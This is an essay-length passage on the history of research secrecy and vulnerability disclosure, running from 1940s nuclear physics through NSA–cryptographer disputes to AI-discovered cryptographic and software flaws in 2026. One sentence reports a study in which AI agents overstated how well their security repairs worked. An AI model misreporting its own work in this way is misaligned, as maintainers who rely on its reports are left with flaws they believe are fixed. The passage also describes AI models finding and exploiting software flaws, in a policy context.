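Germany's reactor work is the best candidate for a case where secrecy made a difference. In 1940 Fermi's group measured how well graphite would work in a reactor, with encouraging results. Szilard wanted to keep the results secret, Fermi thought this absurd, and George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, decided in favour of secrecy. In early 1941 Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and found graphite less promising, and the German project came to rely on heavy water, which was scarce. If the *Physical Review* had printed the American figure, Bothe's colleagues would have had a reason to look for an error.

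The graphite figure may be the most valuable number that any of these physicists withheld, but its effect is uncertain. Some German scientists suspected that purer graphite would work, and cost also seems to have counted against it. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, puts more weight on the army's judgement in early 1942 that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war. Having decided against an industrial effort, Germany would not have built a bomb even if its scientists had had a better figure for graphite. Withholding the figure may therefore have slowed the project further, but it is unlikely to have decided whether Germany built a bomb.

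The effect of self-censorship is clearer for the Soviet Union, the next state to build a bomb. Its spies inside the British and American projects provided much more than the journals would have. Self-censorship could keep knowledge from people who relied on journals, but espionage made it irrelevant in the Soviet case.

In *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of nuclear secrecy in the United States, Alex Wellerstein points out that the refugee scientists started the secrecy before the army had any part in the project. They meant it as an emergency measure that they would control themselves, but within a few years the government had taken it over. Szilard, who had pressed for secrecy harder than anyone, spent much of the war complaining that the army used it to keep scientists on the same project from talking to each other.

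### "Born secret" and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made that takeover permanent. It created a category called Restricted Data, which included "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on making nuclear fuel and using it for power. In ordinary classification, an official decides to restrict a document that the government owns or controls. Under the 1946 Act, information in the category was secret from the start and stayed secret until an official decided to release it. Lawyers came to call this the "born secret" doctrine, although the phrase does not appear in the Act. Read literally, the Act covered even an idea that a private citizen worked out at home from public sources. Congress relaxed the rules in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power stations, but it kept the born secret principle.

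The government tested the doctrine in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former air force pilot, had written an article about the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine. He had never had access to classified documents, and relied on public sources, factory tours and interviews with people in the industry. He wanted to show that secrecy mainly kept American citizens from debating weapons policy. A copy of the draft reached the Department of Energy, and when the editors refused to cut the passages officials objected to, the government asked a federal court to stop publication.

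Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March 1979. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since making a thermonuclear weapon takes a large industrial effort, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He wrote that wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while wrongly ruling against the magazine would only restrict its freedom to publish. When the stakes are that unequal, even a small chance of harm is enough to justify secrecy, and the judge had to rely largely on the government to estimate that chance.

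The case collapsed over the summer. A researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found relevant reports on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos, where officials had put them after mistakenly declassifying them. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that the government was confirming sensitive information by pursuing the case. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, wrote his own account in a long letter to a senator, and a Madison newspaper printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

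No appeals court ever ruled on the doctrine, so nobody knows whether the government can constitutionally apply it to a private person's own ideas. The case also shows how enforcement can backfire. Before the lawsuit, a foreign official reading Morland's article could not have known whether an amateur had guessed correctly. By going to court, the government strongly hinted that he had, an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

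### Cryptographers and the NSA, 1977 to 1981

Someone who read a physics paper still needed factories and rare materials to build a weapon, while someone who read a cryptography paper might need only a computer to use it. This made little difference through most of the Cold War, because almost everyone in America who did advanced work on codes worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed RSA, a practical version, and offered to mail their paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope.

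In July 1977 a man named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University with several talks on cryptography. He warned that American export law treated cryptography as a weapon, and that sharing technical details with foreigners, even at a conference or in a journal, might require a licence. He gave only a home address, but journalists soon found that he worked for the NSA, which said he had acted on his own. MIT stopped mailing out copies of the RSA paper while its lawyers considered the question, and resumed in December. A Stanford lawyer advised Hellman that the university could defend him but might not be able to protect his students, so at Cornell he presented their papers while they stood beside him.

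Government lawyers were unsure that the law could do what Meyer said. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that using the export rules to stop researchers from publishing their own cryptographic ideas would violate the First Amendment. The department did not publicise this advice, so researchers worried about the rules for some time.

The NSA could also use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the patent office can forbid an inventor to discuss an invention if a defence agency objects. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order after applying for a patent on an encryption device. Disobeying it could have meant two years in prison. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government lifted the order in June. It had also imposed a secrecy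 order on a group of inventors in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler, and it lifted that order in the autumn.

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, thought these episodes were harming the agency. He broke its habit of silence with an interview in *Science* in 1978 and a public speech in January 1979. He argued that open research could help foreign governments improve their codes, depriving the United States of intelligence, and might expose weaknesses in American codes. He suggested that the agency needed authority over cryptography like the government's over atomic energy, which would have made cryptographic ideas born secret too.

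He found little support for that in the universities and settled for asking researchers to cooperate. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group with Davida and Hellman among its members. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency would request changes if it saw a problem, and a committee would advise on disagreements, but authors could ignore the request. Davida dissented, arguing that the agency had not shown that open research caused any harm, and that restraints would damage a field that ordinary people's privacy would come to depend on.

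The arrangement resembled Breit's, but the conditions were closer to Szilard's. No war united researchers behind the NSA. Many of them wanted to protect banks and private citizens, and regarded the agency as an opponent whose other job was to read people's messages. The agency could rarely explain its objections without revealing secrets, so authors could not easily tell whether a warning was serious or merely cautious. As strong research groups grew up in Israel and Europe, Americans also saw less point in delaying results that foreigners could publish. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who put it on the internet, where the agency could not recall it. By then the main dispute had begun to move from papers to the export of encryption software.

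The NSA's fear of losing intelligence had some basis, because good encryption spread and made some messages harder to read. But it also came to protect online banking, shopping and private messages. British government cryptographers had discovered the main public-key methods in the early 1970s, but they were kept secret until 1997 and brought the public no comparable benefit in that time. Inman considered only how publication might help an adversary, and gave too little weight to civilian uses that barely existed when he spoke.

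### The Corson report and NSDD-189

By 1982 officials worried about much more than cryptography. In January, Inman, by then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told scientists that the public would turn on them when it learned how much technology the Soviet Union was acquiring, and he suggested voluntary review in other fields. That August, authors withdrew about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department objected.

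The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, to examine the problem. The panel received classified briefings and published its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, in September 1982. It agreed that the Soviet Union was obtaining a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of the damaging transfer came from universities or open publication. Most of it came through theft, illegal sales and legal trade in equipment. The panel recommended "security by accomplishment", meaning that the country should stay ahead by doing better research faster, which is easier when science is open.

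The panel would have allowed limited restrictions on unclassified work in a few grey areas, but only if the technology met all four of these conditions: it was moving quickly from basic science to use, it had a direct military application, it would give the Soviet Union a significant benefit in the near term, and America was the only source or shared it only with countries that kept it equally secure. The last condition is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's concept of counterfactual possession. If the Soviet Union could get the same knowledge from a journal in another country, an American restriction would accomplish little.

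President Reagan simplified this in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985. It defined fundamental research as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and set a policy of leaving those results unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the government was to classify it. An agency that wanted to keep results secret therefore had to take formal responsibility for the restriction, preferably before the work began, rather than rely on vague warnings. The directive left existing statutes in place, including export law and the Atomic Energy Act. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001.

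The directive covers research that the government pays for, which in 1985 included most of the basic science officials were worried about. It does not cover a discovery that a company makes with its own money and computers.

### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

The first of the year's announcements was an ordinary publication by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models. On 28 July its researchers described two attacks that they had found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. The model spent about 60 hours on the HAWK research, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New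 Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code, while experts would have to read the AES result closely to check it. Publishing was easy to justify because HAWK was still a candidate for standardisation. It had no users to put at risk, and the people deciding whether to adopt it could use the news.

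Anthropic's next result concerned cryptographic standards that organisations had already begun to adopt. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break the public-key systems that protect most of the internet, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised post-quantum replacements. The security of two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than earlier methods as the keys become very large. It shared drafts with the US government and, on 16 November, with several outside cryptographers, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*.

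The secret lasted about ten days. The blogger thezvi gives the sequence in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI laboratories were sitting on cryptographic bombshells. The next day *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption, and speculation spread to RSA-2048, a form of RSA in everyday use. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a digital fingerprint of the paper's title. He had not added random text to protect it, so anyone could test guesses against it, and somebody had recovered the title by the next morning.

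Anthropic published the work that evening, 30 November. It explained that the new method is much slower than existing attacks at the key sizes people use, and that it had tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat. More than twenty cryptographers, who had formed a Cryptography Incident Review Group that weekend, agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. They recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems, since far smaller quantum computers would break today's systems. They also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each, which defenders can't know if a company publishes only its successful attacks.

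Some researchers were angry. The mathematician Elliot Glazer said that keeping the result secret for weeks had caused needless panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, put more of the blame on people who would not wait for the papers. Glazer had a point, because the result had no practical consequences and turned out not to need protecting. But Anthropic could say so with confidence only after it had looked for a stronger attack and asked outsiders to check. Two weeks seems a short delay for that, and most of the panic came from rumours about RSA-2048, a system the papers did not attack.

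On 2 December the NSA issued its own warning. It said AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). The agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In a joint statement with two other American agencies, it added that the advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that an executive order earlier in the year had already brought the deadline for federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that eight large technology companies backed the call that evening.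 The internet company Cloudflare moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027.

The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the NSA was not referring to the lattice papers, though many readers had assumed it was. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him saying that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms now in use. Whitehouse had learned of it through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

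On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They were also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

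The public therefore learned that there are weaknesses in the mathematics, that the government considers them urgent but not an immediate danger, and that the remedy is to move to the new standards. The two companies and the agencies withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods, and the exact dates of discovery. They also haven't said how much computing power an attack would take, which outsiders would most need to know to judge the urgency. Computer-security researchers do something similar when they warn users about a software flaw before giving its details, but they can usually offer a patch within weeks.

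Even this limited disclosure gives attackers some help. They now know that there is something to find, that AI models can find it, and that they should look in the older systems, because it is not in the post-quantum standards. It is hard to recommend a remedy without indicating what is wrong. But unlike the physicists of 1940, the companies and agencies also told defenders. If they had said nothing, an adversary might still have inferred the discovery from the sudden silence, as Flerov did, and the owners of vulnerable systems would have had no reason to hurry.

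### Should the research itself have slowed down?

Before its public warning, the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, according to *The New York Times* and the *Financial Times*. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026), which summarises both reports, says that any further work was to take place in a small, closed team that coordinated closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the reports by 4 December. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) observes that the companies' statement of 5 December suggests they are still testing.

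*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing down research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing an attack on systems in use, especially while people need time to fix them. She also welcomes coordination with the security agencies. But she distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing down discovery. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because many capable researchers have tried and failed to break it, so less research means less reason for trust. She adds that a government can't assume mathematical discoveries will stay within its borders or inside a few laboratories.

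Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which *Fortune* disclosed with her article. OpenAI and Anthropic, which cited her argument in their joint statement, have a larger interest because they would bear the cost of a pause. But the argument does not depend on their motives, and one fact in the statement supports it. Two companies separately found weaknesses of this kind within months, so a third with similar models could probably do so too. The NSA could issue its warning only because somebody had looked for such weaknesses.

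The agency's request is easier to defend than the episodes of 1977 might suggest. Replacing cryptography is unusually slow, since every organisation has to find it throughout its systems, and the NSA points out that some devices have it built into hardware that is hard to update. Adversaries are also recording encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. Unlike a software flaw, which stops mattering once everyone has installed the patch, a method for breaking an old cipher would still open those recordings after everyone had moved to a new one. That is a reason to keep the method secret long after the switch.

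Theft is another reason for a pause. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and that the companies believed they could plausibly break some encryption if they used enough computing power. A pause would reduce that risk because spies cannot steal an attack that nobody has developed. Goldwasser's distinction between disclosure and discovery depends on laboratories being able to keep their discoveries secret. The Soviet penetration of the wartime bomb project is a reason to doubt that they can. If only a few American companies can do this work now, a pause of a year or two might let defenders get well ahead. The reported request would also have allowed some research to continue in teams small enough to guard.

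The case for a pause depends mostly on how close other countries' laboratories are, and nobody outside the agencies and the companies has good evidence about that. A pause gains useful time if rivals are several years behind, but if they are only six months behind, it gains little and keeps defenders from learning which systems to replace first. The NSA is also an awkward judge of this, as it was in Inman's day, because its codebreakers would benefit from weaknesses that others don't know about. Cornelißen reports that the agency has been testing cryptographic standards with AI for months and keeping the results secret. The secrecy could be sensible protection, but outsiders could not tell if the agency were keeping some of the weaknesses for its own use. However, the agency has also been urging everyone to abandon the vulnerable systems, which would make little sense if it wanted to preserve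 an advantage.

### Who makes the discoveries now

In 1977 the NSA tried to stop university researchers in cryptography from publishing, and it largely failed. The researchers' careers depended on publishing, they had no commercial product to protect, and they could not have kept their results from colleagues for long. They could also explain their work to a journalist or a judge.

In 2026 the discoveries came from companies using models that outsiders could not examine. The companies decide what to test, whom to tell and what to publish. Academic cryptographers, who had won the argument with Inman, saw the lattice papers by invitation and have seen nothing public on the weaknesses that worried the NSA. A company doesn't need the credit a scientist gets from a paper, and it has commercial reasons to keep a method secret. This makes restraint much easier to arrange than it was in 1939 or 1977,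 since an agency can reach the leading American laboratories with a few telephone calls. It also leaves far fewer people able to object if the restraint is a mistake.

The NSA's public position has changed almost as much. Inman worried that good encryption would spread, whereas his successors are pressing companies to install it faster. Their influence over those who discover weaknesses is largely informal, because NSDD-189 does not govern privately funded work and the Atomic Energy Act does not cover cryptography. What agreement there is binds only the companies that take part. OpenAI and Anthropic noted that "American labs are not the only research labs", and a foreign lab that finds the same weaknesses has no obligation to tell anyone.

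## Why did computer security settle on telling the vendor first?

Someone who finds a software flaw today will usually tell the people who maintain the software, give them some weeks to fix it, and then publish. Programmers settled on this practice, called coordinated disclosure, in the 2000s after a decade of argument. In 1851 locksmiths had faced the same question about disclosing flaws, and many of them came to prefer secrecy.

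### Hobbs and the unpickable locks

Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 to represent an American lock-maker. The best English firms sold their locks as unpickable. On 22 July, in front of eleven witnesses, Hobbs opened a Chubb lock on a strong-room door in Westminster in 25 minutes. He then took up a challenge from Bramah, another firm, which had long offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick the padlock in its shop window. He picked it in 51 hours, spread over 16 days.

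*The Times* worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong people, and some journalists left Hobbs's methods out of their reports. Hobbs and Dodd replied in their 1853 *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than any book could teach them. They argued that honest people needed the information because they didn't already have it. They compared the fuss to an earlier scare about adulterated milk, when timid people had feared that exposing how it was done would teach milkmen to do it.

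Neither side seems to have known much about burglars. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), a history of the lock-picking contests, found no sign that criminals got much better at picking locks after 1851, but they don't seem to have been picking good locks before then either. The safe-maker George Price looked for a case of a thief picking a good modern lock and found none. Only two of the 36 safe-breakings he later reviewed involved lock-picking. Thieves copied keys or broke through walls. So the treatise was probably right that publication would do little harm, but mainly because burglars had easier ways in.

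Publicity improved the locks. Chubb changed its design. Bramah protested that the padlock was nearly forty years old, then said it had corrected the defects. Churchill argues that the contests also drew makers' attention away from weaknesses that mattered more. In 1865 a gang robbed a jeweller's shop in Cornhill by hammering wedges into the frame of the safe and wrenching off the door, without touching the lock.

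### Blaze and the locksmiths

A century and a half later Matt Blaze, a computer-security researcher at AT&T Labs, applied the methods of codebreaking to door locks. He found that in most master-keyed buildings, anyone with an ordinary key and access to the lock it opened could make a master key for the whole system. This took little skill and left no evidence, as he explained in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003). From the autumn of 2002 he quietly warned locksmiths, police and security specialists. He went public in January 2003 because of signs that the details had reached the underground.

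*Master Key Copying Revealed* (Schwartz, 2003) broke the story in *The New York Times*, and furious locksmiths wrote to Blaze. In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze reports that most of the letters made two complaints: everybody already knew about the method, and it was much too dangerous to publish. He thought the complaints contradicted each other, but both could be true if "everybody" meant every locksmith. In a mailing-list reply also titled *Master Key Copying Revealed*, Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, says that anyone who had taken the trade association's course on master keys knew the technique. Secrecy would have been protecting people if no one but locksmiths had known it, but college students and burglars had evidently been passing it around too. In *Locks and Full Disclosure*, Schneier (2003) cites a thief who made his own master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes in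 1994 and stole jewels worth $1.5 million.

The locksmiths had better arguments than those in the angry letters. Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed*, explained that people in physical security generally doubt that customers are the best judges of the threats they face. Cohen (2003), in *Keep it secret, stupid!*, asked Blaze what safer locks would cost to make and how often burglars used such methods in practice. Those were good questions, and a customer who knew the answers might well have kept the old locks. But customers never got to choose, because nobody had told them about the attack. Designs that resisted it already existed, but they sold badly.

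In *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, Blaze compared the 1853 treatise's passage about rogues with a 1953 manual on opening safes, which told locksmiths to destroy the book once they had mastered it. By 2003 computer-security researchers mostly agreed with the treatise, while many locksmiths agreed with the manual. Blaze wondered whether the locksmiths' silence protected their clients or their profession. Some locksmiths had used the master-key method as a shortcut when paying customers lost a key, so keeping it secret was worth money to them. According to Security Laboratories' *PART I EDITORIAL MEDECO* (2020), the association was furious again in 2006 when researchers showed the public another weakness.

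Still, locksmiths had a reason for caution that programmers mostly lack, since locks can't be patched over the internet. The only complete remedies Blaze could offer owners were to give up master keys or replace the locks. The owner has to pay for that, and the manufacturer may not know who the owners are. Telling the manufacturer first therefore achieves much less than telling a software vendor does, because it can improve new locks but the old ones may stay in use for decades.

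### From full disclosure to deadlines

Early computer-security practice resembled the locksmiths' practice of keeping flaws secret. In 1988, after a worm disabled thousands of machines on the internet, the American government funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now known as CERT/CC. People reported flaws to the centre, which told the vendor and said nothing in public until there was a fix. That could take a very long time. Schneier argues that vendors saw no reason to spend money on flaws while they stayed secret, and customers who didn't know about them kept buying.

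Frustrated programmers began posting flaws themselves, and from 1993 many used a mailing list called Bugtraq. This practice is known as *full disclosure*, which *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) defines as sharing everything about an attack with the public immediately. Posters often included working attack code, partly because vendors tended to dismiss a flaw as theoretical until somebody demonstrated it. Publication embarrassed the vendor and warned its customers, but it also showed attackers how to exploit the flaw before any patch existed.

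Even waiting for a patch did not remove the danger. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected some 75,000 computers through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, most of them within ten minutes. The researcher who found the flaw had told Microsoft first, and Microsoft had issued a patch six months before the attack. He then showed sample code for exploiting the flaw at a conference, and the worm's author appears to have borrowed it. Advocates of secrecy and advocates of openness could still disagree about whether to blame the sample code or the people who had not installed the patch.

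*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes the dispute as between practitioners, who favoured full disclosure, and vendors and response centres, which preferred coordination. Deadlines gave both camps part of what they wanted. In October 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report of them, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Vendors got time to work on a flaw in private, but could no longer keep it secret by ignoring the report.

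Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, began in 2014 with a policy of giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The team enforced the deadline strictly at first, and in January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk for the sake of a rule. Project Zero then added a short grace period for patches that were nearly ready. Under a 2021 revision, if a vendor delivers a patch within the 90 days, the team waits another 30 before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90. In July 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without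 describing the flaw.

### One disclosure from start to finish

Early in 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American researcher, found a flaw in the domain name system, which computers use to look up the address of a website. An attacker could use it to send people to a fake version of their bank's website. The flaw was in the design, so it affected products from many vendors, and a patch from one might have exposed the rest.

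Kaminsky told a few specialists, and on 31 March sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a repair. They chose one that made the attack much harder without showing exactly what the attack was. The vendors worked in secret for three months and released their patches together on 8 July. To give network operators about thirty days to install them, Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he gave a talk in early August.

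They got thirteen days, because on 21 July another researcher published a nearly correct guess and a security firm that knew the details briefly posted a full explanation. Attack tools appeared within days. The private stage had worked remarkably well given how many companies had to keep quiet, but once the patches were out, outsiders knew there was a flaw to look for. The patches were also only a partial fix. A complete one required changing how the system verifies its answers, which network operators have been slow to do.

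### Does disclosure speed up patching, and does it bring attacks?

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon tried to measure both effects in the 2000s. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu modelled a vendor choosing when to release a patch and a public body choosing when to publish the flaw. The vendor typically patches later than is best for society because its customers bear much of the damage from attacks. A deadline can correct this, and in the model a longer one does not always produce a better patch.

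*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, examined how quickly vendors released patches. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the site that hosted Bugtraq, and estimated a vendor's chance of releasing a patch on any given day if it had not already done so. Disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. The study was observational, so flaws that became public early may have differed in ways the records do not show. Still, the effect is large and agrees with what the Bugtraq generation said about vendors.

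Announcing a flaw also tends to lower the vendor's share price, which fell by about 0.6 per cent on average across the 147 announcements that Telang and Wattal (2007) examined, and by more when the vendor had no patch ready.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured attacks with honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to record intrusions. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* follows about three hundred flaws, some secret, some public without a patch and some public with one. The patched flaws drew the most attacks on average. When a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had publicised, attacks spiked and then declined. When it patched one that was already public, attacks fell at first and crept up later. The spike probably occurred because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was before many users have installed it. Honeypots count attempts,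 not damage, and the data are more than twenty years old. Still, the result suggests that even a quiet fix informs attackers, and it supports Project Zero's decision to give users extra time after the patch.

### AI and the backlog of fixes

Deadlines made sense when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person days or weeks. AI models can now look for flaws in bulk, and maintainers were already busy. The standard public catalogue of software flaws gained 93,450 entries between the start of 2026 and 9 November, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by the security firm VulnCheck.

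Anthropic's Project Glasswing has reported far more flaws than maintainers have fixed. Since April the company has let selected partners search important software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to release generally, and it has scanned open-source projects itself. By 2 November it had counted 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 appeared in its public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who counted 5,276 flaws after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports. Maintainers had fixed 217 of them, about 4 per cent, and had received reports of another 4,866. Writing for VulnCheck, Garrity calls this a staggering failure.

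That is too harsh. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it misses what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic said in May that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Most of the backlog is also recent, since 4,613 entries were added after 8 September. However, nearly 2,500 flaws were already listed by then, and the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 over the next eight weeks.

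Human review limits how quickly flaws can be handled, both by those who report them and by the maintainers who receive the reports. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who agreed to take them in bulk, leaving the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down as early as May, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

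A deadline works by threatening to publicize a flaw that the vendor could fix but would rather not. It worked on Microsoft, which had engineers to reassign and a share price to protect. A volunteer with two hundred reports may be willing to fix the flaws but have only the weekend to work on them. If the finder publishes on day 90 anyway, attackers get a list of unrepaired flaws. But if the finder keeps waiting, companies that are merely slow will learn that the deadline is negotiable.

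Allowing more time for fixes is also risky, because other people can use AI models to find the same bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which models searched old versions of programs for 21 known bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The models may have recalled some of these, but on the nine bugs that none of them could recall, the scores still rose from none to one to five. The tests also found 316 other bugs, of which maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189. Because the versions were old, others had had years to find the same bugs, so the overlap is little evidence of how quickly a rival would find them. More worryingly, Garrity's count of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in eight weeks, which he attributes to other people finding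 the bugs first, though some may be the same flaw reported twice. If independent discovery is becoming common, Rescorla's old argument that attackers seldom find the same flaw as defenders is no longer very reassuring, and each extra month of secrecy protects users less.

AI might also write the patches. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, using five software environments built around flaws with no published solution. Some were real flaws that they had reported privately and that were still unpatched. Several AI systems tried both to exploit the flaws and to repair them. Repair scored higher in two environments and attack in three. Where the gap was largest, attack averaged 0.60 out of 1 and repair 0.08, although the two scores use different criteria. The repairs were also fragile. In 92 of 524 tests where the original exploit had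 stopped working, a different one succeeded. When an attacking agent could read the defender's changes and respond, it won 115 of 117 rounds.

The researchers chose software they knew well, the rounds were not independent, and the attacker also won a round if the repair broke the program, so those figures do not establish that AI favours attackers in general. The study does give maintainers good reason to distrust a machine-written patch that has passed only one test, especially as the agents tended to overstate how well their repairs worked. In nine of the twelve cases where an agent reported a complete repair of one of the nonpublic flaws, the repair earned less than full marks.

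A finder with more resources can do some of the checking. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes how Anthropic told the maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, that outsiders could reach code they had no need to reach, and supplied patches. Claude examined the fix in version 10.5 and found two gaps, which version 10.6 closed after Anthropic worked with the maintainers on further changes. Most maintainers get much less help than this with a report.

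Telling the maintainer first still makes sense, because nobody else can repair the software for all its users. A standard disclosure deadline is harder to defend when one finder can send thousands of reports at once. Finders could hold reports back until a maintainer has time to handle them, and send the dangerous ones first with a tested patch. Ranking the reports would help a good deal, since attackers use few of the flaws that researchers record. Of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic on VulnCheck's list, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have exploited. But nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will use, and attackers with better models may be able to use more of them.

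## How have biologists decided what to leave out, and how much does a paper give away?

A security researcher who finds a software flaw can tell the vendor and wait for a patch before publishing. A biologist who finds a way to make a virus more dangerous has no vendor to tell, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch. Biologists have therefore argued about blunter choices, such as whether to do an experiment at all and which parts of it to publish.

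### Asilomar

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and Berg's group worried that some combinations might produce bacteria that made people ill. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied.

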